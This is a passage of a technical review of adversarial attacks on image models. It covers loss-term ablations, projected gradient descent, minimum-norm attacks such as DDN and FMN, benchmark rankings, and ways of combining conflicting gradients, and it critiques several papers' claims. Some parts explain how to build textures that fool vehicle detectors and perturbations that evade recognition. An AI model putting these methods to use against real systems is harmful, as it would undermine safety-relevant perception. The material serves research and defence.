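Some attacks are meant to change one output of a model and leave its other outputs alone. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests such attacks on networks that perform three tasks on the same image. For the indoor scenes of the NYUv2 dataset, the network labels every pixel and estimates both depth and the direction each surface faces. The tasks share much of the network, so an attack on one tends to damage the others too. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*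 (2024) cites earlier studies with the same finding.

In the comparison attack, the chosen task has a weight of 1 and the others have weights of 0. Guo and colleagues add the other two losses with negative weights. Because the search maximises the sum, it then tries to raise the loss on the chosen task while keeping the others low. These are the results when pixel labelling is the chosen task and the budget is 4 levels:

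| | Overlap with correct labels (higher is better) | Depth error | Surface angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Attack without protective terms | 10.11 | 78.36 | 36.23 |
| Attack with protective terms | 12.32 | 39.56 | 23.21 |

The depth error nearly doubles without the protective terms. With them, both other tasks do slightly better than on the unaltered image, and the attack on the labels is only a little weaker. The attack without them (middle row) is the better choice if the only aim is to find out how badly the labelling can go wrong, but it is useless for studying errors confined to one task.

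The attack still harms the other tasks if the protective weights are too small, while weights that are too large improve those tasks beyond their original level and weaken the attack. The weights seem to have been too large in one test, where the attack targeted depth. The labelling score rose from 46.6 to 52.8, and the depth error reached 225, compared with 241 without protection. With weights that Guo and colleagues set by hand, the labelling score was 47.1 and the depth error was 230.

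The first of these two results came from a rule that adjusts the weights automatically. After every step of the attack, the rule compares each protected task's loss with its loss on the unaltered image and changes that task's weight in proportion to the difference. For example, if the weight is −1, the adjustment rate is 0.5 and the loss has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, the new weight is −1.1. Whenever the loss is at or below its original level, the rule also reduces the adjustment rate for that task so that the weight stabilizes.

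On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the attack on the chosen task was sometimes stronger with the protective terms than without them. One such task was estimating disparity, the shift of each point between two camera views, which indicates how far away the point is. With the same budget of 4 levels, the disparity error was 825 without the protective terms and 1,008 with them. The unprotected search could have found the same perturbation as the protected one, so its best possible disparity loss was at least as high. It must therefore have missed the best perturbation, unless the reported error differs a lot from the loss it maximised. Either way, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protective terms.

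In a later version of the paper, Guo and colleagues repeat the tests on networks hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images). The protective terms again kept the other tasks at their original level in almost every case. But the tables list exactly the same scores on unaltered images for the hardened and the ordinary networks. Identical scores are very unlikely, because adversarial training normally changes them, so it is unclear which level the attack preserved.

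In generative models, the missing term may be the one for output quality. Kos and colleagues, for example, used only a classifier as the loss and sometimes got implausible pictures.

### Without the smoothness term

Liu and colleagues' smoothness term is the total variation of the car's texture. If *a* is the difference between a point and the next one down, and *b* the difference between that point and the next one across, the term is

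$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{\text{all points}} \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

A texture of a single colour scores zero, and fine noise scores high. Without this term, one might expect a noisier texture and a stronger attack, since the search has one goal fewer to satisfy. The success rate fell instead:

| Term removed | Detectors used in the optimisation | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
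| None | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| Detection loss | 40.71% | 41.68% | 46.95% |
| Feature loss | 57.91% | 68.75% | 64.93% |
| Smoothness loss | 63.67% | 67.90% | 66.45% |

Liu and colleagues explain that fine noise doesn't survive changes of distance, angle and lighting, whereas smooth patterns do. This is plausible, because they optimised the texture on pictures from 60 simulated locations and tested it at 20 others, so a texture could fit the first set too closely. If so, the smoothness term mainly helps the attack work under new conditions, and without it the attack would do well during optimisation but poorly afterwards. The term might also help the optimisation itself. Comparing the attack loss during optimisation with and without the term would help separate the two explanations.

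The detection loss, the main attack term, lowers the confidence of every predicted box that sufficiently overlaps the car. Without it, the success rate is roughly half as high. The attack still has some effect because the feature loss disrupts the detector's internal features, but it is unclear how much of the remaining 40% or so is due to this disruption. An attack counts as a success whenever the detector's confidence is below 50%, which may also happen with an ordinary car seen from an awkward angle or from the maximum distance of 40 metres. Testing an unaltered car and one with a random texture from the same viewpoints would give the baseline.

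Removing the feature loss weakened the attack by 18.9 points on the detectors used in the optimisation. On unfamiliar models, it weakened the attack less, by 13.3 points on the convolutional networks and 15.1 on the vision transformers. The term clearly helps, but the table doesn't really support Liu and colleagues' argument that it mainly helps the attack transfer to other detectors.

### Judging an ablation

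An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure what it contributes. Ablating a loss term can be misleading if nobody retunes the remaining weights. Suppose the linear classifier's loss is the distance *r* plus two identical copies of the clipped margin, each with a weight of 0.3. Their combined weight of 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5, so the minimum is a successful attack at *r* = 2. Removing one copy leaves a weight of 0.3, and the minimum becomes the unaltered photo. An ablation table would show success falling from 100% to 0%, even though the second copy is redundant, since raising the remaining weight to 0.6 restores the attack.

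The comparisons by Lei and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues are fair in one respect: they leave only one loss term, so there is no ratio of weights to retune. Liu and colleagues remove one of three terms, so the ratio between the remaining two matters. They don't state the weights of the three losses or mention any retuning, so other weights might recover some of the lost success.

A fixed budget can hide the effect of removing a distance term. With a budget of 4 levels, the PSNR can't fall below 36.1 dB, even if the attack changes every value by all 4. With a budget of 64 levels, it can fall to 12 dB. In the linear example, the search that minimises ln *p* goes straight to the limit, so the result looks terrible if the limit is 10 and almost perfect if it is 2.1. An ablation under a tight budget shows whether that budget is enough by itself, and a looser budget requires a new test.

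An ablation should also report results for every goal, including the one that the removed term represents. Liu and colleagues give only success rates, so their table doesn't show how much rougher the texture becomes without the smoothness term. Judged by success rate alone, the version of Lei and colleagues' attack without the similarity term would tie for first place, although its images look worst.

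If removing a term makes the results worse, the remaining attack may be degenerate or merely weaker. It is degenerate if it fails to meet a goal so completely that the result is useless. Retuning the remaining weights won't help much in that case, because none of them represents the missing goal. Comparing the attack with trivial alternatives is a good way to tell the two cases apart. An attack is degenerate if it succeeds no more often than the unaltered images, or if it was meant to be imperceptible but its images are as conspicuous as random noise that uses the whole budget. An attack that is still clearly better than these alternatives is merely weaker. This appears to be true of Liu and colleagues' attack without the smoothness term, and of the versions of LAMP that Ishmam and colleagues tested without one of its first four terms.

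A loss term is redundant if removing it and retuning the attack changes the results for each goal no more than rerunning the same attack does. A term can also look redundant because its weight is too small, so raising its weight tenfold in the full loss is a useful check before calling it redundant.

Removing terms one at a time can also hide a term's effect when another part of the method serves the same goal. For example, an attack with both a distance term and a tight perturbation budget may still produce good-looking images when either is removed, but visible noise when both are. Separate ablations would then make both seem unnecessary, so when two parts serve the same goal, the ablation should include a run without either.

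## Replacing a weighted term with a fixed limit

An attacker can take a goal out of the loss without giving it up, by turning it into a limit. The search then minimises the attack loss alone, among perturbations that respect the limit. With *A*, *P* and *Q* as before, the problem is

$$\min_\delta\; A(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\delta) \le \epsilon, \quad Q(x+\delta) \le q$$

where ε caps the perturbation and *q* caps the damage to the output. This is the constrained form. Its numbers are easier to interpret than weights. "No pixel value may change by more than 8 levels" means the same for every photo and model, whereas the effect of a weight of 8 depends on the units of both terms.

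A fixed limit can also select unsupported points, which no choice of weight can do. Attack F, for example, succeeds on 65% of photos and is noticed by 16% of viewers, but it doesn't have the best weighted score at any weight. If the attacker instead maximizes the success rate while keeping visibility at or below 16%, F is the best choice, because A, B and C are too visible and D and E succeed less often.

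The same happens on the linear classifier with a margin of 4 − 2*r*. The probability *p* of the correct class keeps falling as *r* grows, so the best perturbation with *r* ≤ ε has *r* = ε. It reaches halfway to the decision boundary when ε = 1 and lies on the boundary when ε = 2. Minimizing a weighted sum of *p* and *r* can't produce either perturbation, because the best *r* jumps from 0 to 2.77 as the weight changes.

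Fixed limits can recover any Pareto-optimal perturbation, whatever the shape of the front. If each limit is set to the value that this perturbation has, no other perturbation within the limits can have a lower attack loss, because it would dominate the first. Assion and colleagues write that with a suitable weight, the weighted and fixed-limit forms have similar, or sometimes the same, solutions. The linear classifier shows that the solutions are not always the same.

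However, solving the problem with a fixed limit doesn't guarantee a Pareto-optimal solution. The clipped margin is zero everywhere past the decision boundary, so all points there tie, and with a loose limit a solution may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. A gradient search may also miss the true minimum.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD is the standard way to solve the constrained form when the limit is on a norm. After each step, it moves the image to the nearest permitted one, which is called projection. For an L∞ limit, projection only requires clipping each pixel value to its own permitted range.

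Suppose an image has two pixels with values 100 and 252, the limit is 8 and the step is 5. The permitted ranges are 92 to 108 and 244 to 255, since no value can exceed 255. The attack is untargeted, so it moves each pixel in the direction that raises the cross-entropy of the correct class:

| Round | Slopes of the cross-entropy | After the step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 105, 257 | 105, 255 |
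| 2 | 0.2, −0.05 | 110, 250 | 108, 250 |
| 3 | 0.1, −0.2 | 113, 245 | 108, 245 |
| 4 | 0.1, −0.2 | 113, 240 | 108, 244 |

The second pixel rises and then falls because the slopes change as the image changes. A one-step attack would have left it at 255.

An L2 limit needs a different projection from an L∞ limit. A perturbation of (6, −8) has length 10, so an L2 limit of 5 halves it to (3, −4), which keeps its direction. An L∞ limit of 5 would clip it to (5, −5) and change its direction. L2 attacks also usually divide the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

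SSIM and LPIPS have no such shortcut, because finding the nearest image with an LPIPS below 0.05 is itself a difficult optimisation problem. This is one reason so many attacks limit a norm, even though norms are a poor measure of how visible a change is.

### The smallest perturbation that succeeds

Using one fixed limit for many photos is wasteful, much as using one weight is. If one photo is at distance 1 from the classifier's decision boundary and another is at distance 2, an attack with an unclipped loss and a limit of 1.5 moves both by 1.5. This fools the classifier only on the first photo, which needed a move of 1.

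The reverse problem avoids this by minimising the size of the perturbation subject to a wrong label. It is harder to solve because the set of images with a wrong label has no simple shape, so the code can't project onto it, and the label has no useful gradient.

One way to find the smallest limit at which PGD succeeds is to run it repeatedly with different limits. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, doubles the limit after each failure until the attack succeeds, or halves it after each success until the attack fails. It then repeatedly halves the gap between the largest failed limit and the smallest successful one. If the smallest successful limit for a photo is 5.3 levels, the search tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125. These ten runs get within about 0.01 levels of the true value, assuming every run finds a successful attack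 whenever one exists.

Carlini and Wagner instead search for the weighting constant *c*, which is slow because the best value varies widely. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran this attack on MNIST and found that the best constants ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Models trained on attacked images often needed larger constants than ordinary models did.

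Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), needs neither a constant nor repeated runs. It stores the direction of the perturbation and its length separately. In each iteration it

1. adds a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy, which changes the direction;
2. multiplies the permitted length by 1.05 if the current image still gets the correct label, or by 0.95 if it doesn't;
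3. rescales the perturbation to exactly that length and clips the pixels to their valid range.

At the end it returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the model. The step length shrinks during the run so that the direction settles.

On the linear classifier, the perturbation's direction never changes, so only its length matters. The length starts at 1, grows by 5% per iteration and first crosses the boundary in iteration 15, at 2.079. After that, the attack alternates between failure and success. Each pair of iterations multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths slowly decrease, reaching 2.002 in iteration 45. The flat start of *p*, which delayed the weighted sum, doesn't delay DDN because DDN uses only the direction of the gradient.

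Rony and colleagues compared 100 iterations of DDN with a full Carlini–Wagner search of nine constants and up to 10,000 iterations for each. These are the untargeted results on 1,000 images per dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Gradients computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 1.396 | 54,007 |
| | DDN | 100% | 1.456 | 100 |
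| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 |
| | DDN | 100% | 0.150 | 100 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 |
| | DDN | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 |

The ImageNet run took over 35 hours with the Carlini–Wagner attack and about ten minutes with DDN. With 300 iterations, DDN also succeeded on every ImageNet photo, with a mean perturbation size of 0.375. DeepFool, an older attack that treats the network as linear at each step, had a lower median on ImageNet (0.27, against 0.32 for DDN with either 100 or 300 iterations), but it failed on 1.5% of the photos.

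The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, extends the same idea to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Until it first succeeds, it sets the limit by estimating the distance to the boundary instead of growing the limit by a fixed percentage. The estimate is the margin divided by the size of the margin's slope. On the linear classifier, this gives the exact distance, 4/2 = 2, in one step. On a network the estimate is only approximate, so after its first success FMN grows and shrinks the limit much as DDN does.

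### A multiplier that adjusts itself

Augmented Lagrangian attacks keep a weight but let the limit set it. Write the limit as *h*(δ) ≤ 0, so that *h* is positive while the perturbation violates it. For the goal "the probability of the correct class is at most 50%", *h* is *p* − 0.5. The attack minimises

$$D(\delta) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \mu + \rho\, h(\delta)\big)^2 - \mu^2\Big]$$

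where *D* is the distance, μ is the weight, which optimisers call a multiplier, and ρ is a positive constant. After each round it updates the multiplier:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \rho\, h(\delta)\big)$$

The multiplier therefore rises while the attack violates the limit, faster for larger violations, and falls once the attack is strictly within the limit. Qin and colleagues' rule for audio also adapts a weight during the run, but the adjustment depends only on whether the attack succeeded.

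Here is the method on the linear classifier with *D* = *r* and ρ = 10. Gradient descent starts from the unaltered photo, and each later round starts where the last one stopped:

| Round | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier μ | 0 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 19.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Distance *r* | 0 | 0 | 3.80 | 3.66 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 2.69 | 2.21 | 2.02 |

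The photo doesn't move for the first five rounds because *p* is too flat at the start, and the multiplier μ rises by 4.8 each round. In round 6, μ is large enough to move the photo, which overshoots the boundary at *r* = 2. The photo now satisfies the limit by a margin, so μ falls and the photo moves back.

It settles at the boundary with μ = 2, which no ordinary weighted sum of *r* and *p* achieves. The squared term makes this possible by bending the loss upwards around the boundary, which creates a minimum where there was none. If ρ is too small, the loss bends too little and the true minimum can lie elsewhere.

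ALMA (Rony et al., 2021) is an augmented Lagrangian attack. Such attacks need a gradient for each goal but no projection, so they can constrain LPIPS or output quality as well as norms, but the attacker has to choose ρ and an update schedule.

### How the methods rank

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. All attacks ran with their default settings. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, they used the search over limits described above.

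The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. Suppose the best known distances for two images are 1 and 3, and an attack finds 2 and 3. The best known distances average 2, and the attack's average 2.5. The scale starts at 3, the larger of the two best known distances, so the attack scores (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 2) = 50%. An attack scores 100% only if it matches the best known distance on every image, and even then smaller perturbations may exist.

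These are L2 scores, in per cent, on the five CIFAR-10 models. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

| Attack (implementation) | Undefended | Certified defence | Training for unseen attacks | Obfuscated gradients | Training with extra data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD (original) | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
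| FMN (AdvLib) | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| PGD (Foolbox) | 93.6 | 60.6 | 87.3 | 70.6 | 86.4 | 79.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner (Foolbox) | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| ALMA (AdvLib) | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |

DDN and APGD tie, so an attack designed for a fixed limit can, with a search over limits, do as well as one designed to find the smallest perturbation. ALMA has the best score in the table on two models and the worst on two others. One of those two has a defence that makes gradients misleading, which could easily keep ALMA's multiplier from converging, but that doesn't explain the bad result on the other. Every attack ran with its default settings, so tuning might have helped.

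The Carlini–Wagner attack has a low mean because it normally runs for far longer than the benchmark allows, not because its loss is poor. On the undefended model, it comes within about three points of the best attack.

An attack's score can depend more on the implementation than on the method. On the model trained with extra data, PGD scored 94.9% in one library and 29.4% in another. APGD's L2 score on ImageNet was 95.9% in AdvLib and 36.2% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy as its attack loss, while AdvLib used a ratio of logit differences. Anyone who reports that a new attack beats PGD should therefore specify which PGD implementation and loss they compared it with.

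Nearly all the top attacks in the benchmark normalise or project the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. People who helped build the benchmark also invented several of the attacks it ranks, including DDN and FMN, though anyone can rerun its public code. The benchmark ranks attacks only by the norm of their perturbations, so a high score doesn't mean that people would notice the perturbations less.

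### Why so many pixels end at the limit

All perturbations within a fixed limit count as equally good. If the limit is 16 levels per pixel, a perturbation that changes a few pixels slightly and one that changes every pixel by 16 levels are both acceptable, and optimizing the attack loss usually produces the second kind.

If the loss were exactly linear, with slope *gᵢ* at pixel *i*, changing each pixel by *δᵢ* would gain the attacker the sum of *gᵢδᵢ*. Within an L∞ limit, this sum is largest when every pixel with a nonzero slope changes by the full ε, however small its slope. Within an L2 limit, the best changes would be proportional to the slopes, so pixels with small slopes would change little.

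Dai and colleagues link this saturation to the coloured speckle and ringing around edges that strong attacks leave. Their PSNR figures suggest how extensive the saturation is. With a limit of 16 levels, PGD gave 28.6 dB, equivalent to a typical change of about 9.5 levels. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum by accumulating past gradients, gave 26.9 dB, or about 11.5 levels. Momentum keeps pixel values changing in the same direction, so more of them probably reach the limit.

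### A penalty inside the limit

Their remedy, ST, puts a weighted term back inside the limit. It minimises

$$-J(\delta) + \lambda \max_i |\delta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

where *J* is the cross-entropy of the correct class and λ is the strength of the penalty. Pixel values must also stay in their valid range.

The penalty has a sharp corner wherever two pixels tie for the largest change, which makes it awkward to combine with the projection. ST therefore handles it through a second set of numbers, the dual variable *v*, with one entry per pixel value. The penalty equals the largest possible sum of *vᵢδᵢ* when the absolute values of *v* add up to at most λ, because the best *v* puts everything on the largest change. The attack then alternates between two updates:

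$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathcal{P}_\epsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha(u_t - v_t)\big)$$

$$v_{t+1} = \mathcal{P}_\lambda\big(v_t + \beta(2\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t)\big)$$

Here *u* is the direction that the underlying attack proposes, such as MI-FGSM's momentum, and α and β are step sizes. The perturbation moves in the proposed direction minus *v*, and the code clips it to the permitted range. Then *v* moves towards the perturbation extrapolated one step ahead. If the absolute values of *v* add up to more than λ, the projection 𝒫_λ reduces them all by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they add up to λ. The pixels that have moved furthest keep the largest entries in *v*, which hold them back.

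Two pixels with constant slopes of 2 and 1 illustrate the effect, with α = 1, β = 0.5, λ = 1 and a limit of 4:

| Step | Perturbation without the penalty | Perturbation with the penalty | *v* after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0.75, 0.25 |

The penalty slows the leading pixel in step 2, but both pixels still end at the limit. Once one pixel is at the limit, the largest change can't grow, so moving the others there adds no penalty. If the loss is linear, minimising it with the penalty puts every pixel at the limit when λ is less than the sum of the absolute slopes, which is 3 here, and leaves the photo unaltered when λ is greater.

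As written, then, the formula doesn't discourage saturation. Dai and colleagues observe that the largest change usually stays at ε with ST, and suggest that the benefit may come from fewer pixels reaching that limit. If so, the benefit probably depends on the path the updates take in only ten steps, and might shrink in a longer run. Counting the saturated pixels after 10 and 100 steps would test this.

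The convergence theorem assumes a convex loss and requires β to be smaller than 1/α. The default settings are β = 160 and 1/α = 159.4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for them.

Adding ST to MI-FGSM still lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and raised the success rate from 42.9% to 44.2%. Across seven underlying attacks, LPIPS fell by between 7% and 31%, and the success rate rose slightly for six of them. For MI-FGSM, varying λ gave better trade-offs than varying the plain attack's budget, so a smaller budget alone doesn't explain the gain.

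Dai and colleagues varied the penalty strength, which they report as λ divided by the number of pixel values, from 0.1 to 5.0 for MI-FGSM. The best trade-offs lay between 0.5 and 3.0, where the images scored better on the quality measures and the success rate peaked slightly. Beyond that range, both the success rate and the perturbation collapsed. This fits the linear example, in which the unaltered photo minimizes the loss when the penalty is too strong.

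The useful range differs between attacks, so each new one needs its own sweep. The chosen strengths run from 0.25 for PGD to 3.9 for OPS, the strongest of the seven attacks. The strengths were also chosen on the same 1,000 images used for the final results, which favours ST a little.

They also tried penalties on the L2 and L1 norms in the same algorithm, with MI-FGSM as the underlying attack and a limit of 16 levels:

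| | No penalty | L∞ penalty | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 42.86% | 44.19% | 44.58% | 42.44% |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 26.92 | 29.48 | 28.35 | 28.70 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.198 | 0.258 | 0.241 |
| NIQE (lower is better) | 13.08 | 10.36 | 9.52 | 7.68 |
| FID (lower is better) | 59.85 | 57.65 | 68.62 | 64.50 |

The L∞ penalty is best on PSNR, LPIPS and FID but worst on NIQE, where the L1 penalty is clearly best. The L2 penalty's success rate is 0.39 points higher than the L∞ penalty's, although according to the text the L∞ penalty has the highest. No penalty is best on every measure, and without judgments from human viewers it is hard to say whether the difference in LPIPS or the one in NIQE matters more.

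The comparison may also depend on λ, the strength of each penalty. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by 8 levels, the L∞ norm is 8, the L2 norm is about 3,100 and the L1 norm is about 1.2 million, so the same λ has a very different effect with each penalty. Dai and colleagues kept the underlying attack, budget, number of steps and surrogate the same, but do not mention tuning λ separately for each penalty. Testing a range of λ values for each one would make the comparison fair.

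## Handling loss terms whose gradients conflict

Fixed limits suit goals with an obvious cut-off, such as the largest change per pixel. Many attacks still have several terms in the loss, and a step that lowers their sum can lower one term while raising another. Some methods therefore compute each term's gradient separately and decide at every step how to combine them.

Each goal's improving direction is the negative gradient of its loss term. A small step improves the goal if the step's inner product with this direction is positive, and worsens the goal if the inner product is negative. Two goals conflict if their improving directions have a negative inner product, meaning they are more than 90 degrees apart.

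Suppose an image has two pixels. The improving direction is *a* = (1, 0) for the attack and *b* = (−3, 1) for imperceptibility. Their inner product is −3, so the goals conflict. The sum of the two directions is (−2, 1), which has an inner product of −2 with *a*, so a step that way weakens the attack. Two other combinations improve both goals. The table scales each step to length 1 so that the gains are comparable:

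| Combination | Direction | Gain for the attack | Gain for imperceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 1) | −0.89 | 3.13 |
| Sum after projection | (0.1, 1.3) | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Shortest weighted average | (0.059, 0.235) | 0.24 | 0.24 |

### Projection and the shortest average

The projected sum comes from PCGrad, a method that Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed for training one network on several tasks. If two directions conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that works against the other:

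$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\, b, \qquad b' = b - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\, a$$

Here *a*′ = (0.1, 0.3) is perpendicular to *b*, and *b*′ = (0, 1) is perpendicular to *a*. Their sum is (0.1, 1.3). Directions that don't conflict stay as they are.

The minimum-norm method, from Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the directions. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. For two goals they give the weight on *a* directly:

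$$\alpha = \frac{(b-a)\cdot b}{\|a-b\|^2}$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. In the example α is 13/17. The weighted averages of *a* and *b* form a line segment, and the shortest one is perpendicular to it unless it lies at an end. It therefore has the same inner product with *a* as with *b*, which is why both goals improve equally. As *Multiple Wasserstein Gradient Descent Algorithm for Multi-Objective Distributional Optimization* (2025) explains, the method looks for the direction in which the smallest improvement is as large as possible.

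Both results are still weighted sums. The projected one is 4*a* + 1.3*b*, a ratio of about 3.1 to 1, and the shortest average has a ratio of 3.25 to 1. Any ratio between 3 and 3.33 improves both goals here, but this range moves as the image changes, so a fixed weight may not stay inside it. Dividing each gradient by its L2 length before adding gives a ratio of 3.16, which also improves both goals. With two goals, this normalisation always improves both unless the directions are exactly opposed, so an attack with two terms may not need a more elaborate method.

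Attacks that use only the sign of the combined gradient lose this property. Both successful directions in the table have the signs (1, 1), and a step of (1, 1) changes imperceptibility by −3 + 1 = −2. Clipping the perturbation to a budget can also turn a good step into a bad one.

Conflicting gradients aren't always harmful. Yu and colleagues point out that adding the gradients is the correct way to lower the summed loss, even when they conflict. They expect trouble when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss curves strongly upwards. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and because the slopes change along the way, the step improves the dominant goal less and harms the other more than you would predict from the initial slopes.

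### Where the search stops

The minimum-norm method converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. To a first approximation, no small step from such a point improves every goal. Sener and Koltun note that the point needn't be Pareto-optimal, although every Pareto-optimal point is stationary. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) compares this to ordinary gradient descent, which can stop somewhere other than the global minimum if the loss isn't convex.

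Suppose two parts of the decision boundary lie in opposite directions from the photo being attacked, at distances 2 and 3. A perturbation that ends on the farther part can be stationary, because the attack term pushes it directly outwards and the distance term pulls it directly back. The perturbation of length 2 also reaches the boundary and is smaller, but the attack can't get there through steps that each improve both goals.

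Neither method finds the trade-off that the user wants, either. The linear classifier's boundary is at distance 2. If a perturbation has length 1 and points in the most effective direction, the gradients of the attack and distance terms are exactly opposite, so both projections and the shortest average are zero. The photo then stops changing while it is still correctly classified. If the perturbation points slightly the wrong way, both methods turn it towards the best direction and then stop at a length that depends on the starting point and the step size. The attacker still has to set the strength by some other means, such as a limit.

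A goal with a zero gradient stops the minimum-norm method, since putting all the weight on that goal makes the weighted average of the gradients zero. The squared distance has a zero gradient at the unaltered photo, so an attack that starts there never moves. A clipped margin has a zero gradient once it reaches its floor, so an attack on several models would stop as soon as one model's margin reached its floor.

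Yu and colleagues prove that, with two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the plain sum or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They argue that training rarely gets stuck at such a point because each step uses a random sample of the data, which makes the gradients noisy. An attack on one photo and one known model usually has no such noise. With three or more goals, removing a conflict with one goal can bring back a conflict with another. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) observes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to analyse in general, and that it relies on projecting in random order.

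### Projection in a portrait defence

Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense*, use projection to protect portraits against face-editing models. Their method, GRASP, has three aims:

- make the edit of the protected photo differ as much as possible from the edit of the original;
- keep the SSIM between the protected photo and the original high;
- keep the coarse structure of the photo unchanged, as measured by a wavelet transform that separates it from fine detail.

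The third aim is based on the argument that people notice coarse changes more easily than fine ones. As printed, the signs in GRASP's formulas would make the edits more alike, so they are worth checking before reimplementing the method.

GRASP divides each gradient by its L1 norm and then takes the three pairs. If the gradients in a pair conflict, the method projects each onto the plane perpendicular to the other. It then takes a weighted sum within each pair and a weighted sum of the three results. This doesn't guarantee that the total is conflict-free, although Li and colleagues call it that. If the two visual gradients agree with each other but both conflict with the defence gradient, the method adds their weighted sum to the total without projecting it against the defence gradient.

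They count a defence as successful if the two edits differ by more than 0.05 in L2 distance. The ablation appears to use celebrity photos and the editing model StarGAN, since its last row matches their results for that pair:

| Terms in the loss | Success rate | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Average difference between edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence only | 100% | 34.2 | 0.031 | 0.504 |
| Defence and SSIM | 100% | 35.8 | 0.018 | 0.455 |
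| All three, without projection | 24.8% | 44.2 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| All three, with projection | 100% | 39.8 | 0.008 | 0.465 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the unresolved conflict caused the drop to 24.8%. However, the version without projection has by far the best image quality, so neither it nor the full method dominates the other. Too much weight on the visual terms would produce the same pattern.

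The balance between the terms may well have changed too. The formula for the plain sum gives all three terms a weight of 1, and Li and colleagues don't say whether they used other weights in the ablation. When no gradients conflict, the full method's published settings multiply the defence gradient by 129, the SSIM gradient by 26 and the coarse-structure gradient by 22, so the defence gets about five to six times the weight of either visual term.

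Retuned weights could plausibly have closed much of the gap. The average difference of 0.040 is just under the threshold of 0.05, so a modest shift towards the defence might have pushed many photos over it. A sweep of the coarse-structure weight would show whether retuning is enough. Zero weight gives the attack in the second row, with 35.8 dB and full success, and full weight gives the one in the third. If some weight in between also gives about 39.8 dB and 100% success, the projection has no advantage over tuning the weight. Li and colleagues report no such test and give no figures for how often the gradients conflicted. Specialised optimisers gave no improvement over ordinary weighted averages in the multi-task experiments of Xin and colleagues, so any advantage of the projection over retuned weights needs to be demonstrated.

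Projection doesn't remove the need for tuning either. GRASP has nine weights for three loss terms, whereas the plain sum has two ratios to tune. Raising one of GRASP's weights from 9 to 11 increased the success rate significantly and lowered the PSNR.

The abstract's combination of 100% success and more than 40 dB holds for only one of the four models tested:

| Model | Success rate | PSNR (dB) |
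|---|---|---|
| HiSD | 100% | 40.9 to 41.5 |
| StarGAN | 100% | 39.4 to 39.8 |
| AttGAN | 76.2% to 96.2% | 38.0 to 38.2 |
| SimSwap (face swapping) | 96% | 39.6 |

On StarGAN, an earlier defence called AF beats GRASP on both image quality and the difference between edits, and matches its success rate. But AF succeeded on only 14.5% of the celebrity photos with AttGAN, and a light Gaussian blur cut its success on StarGAN from 100% to 3.2%, while GRASP stayed at 100%. GRASP looks like a good defence overall, but it remains unproven that the projection is the reason.

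### When one goal dominates without conflict
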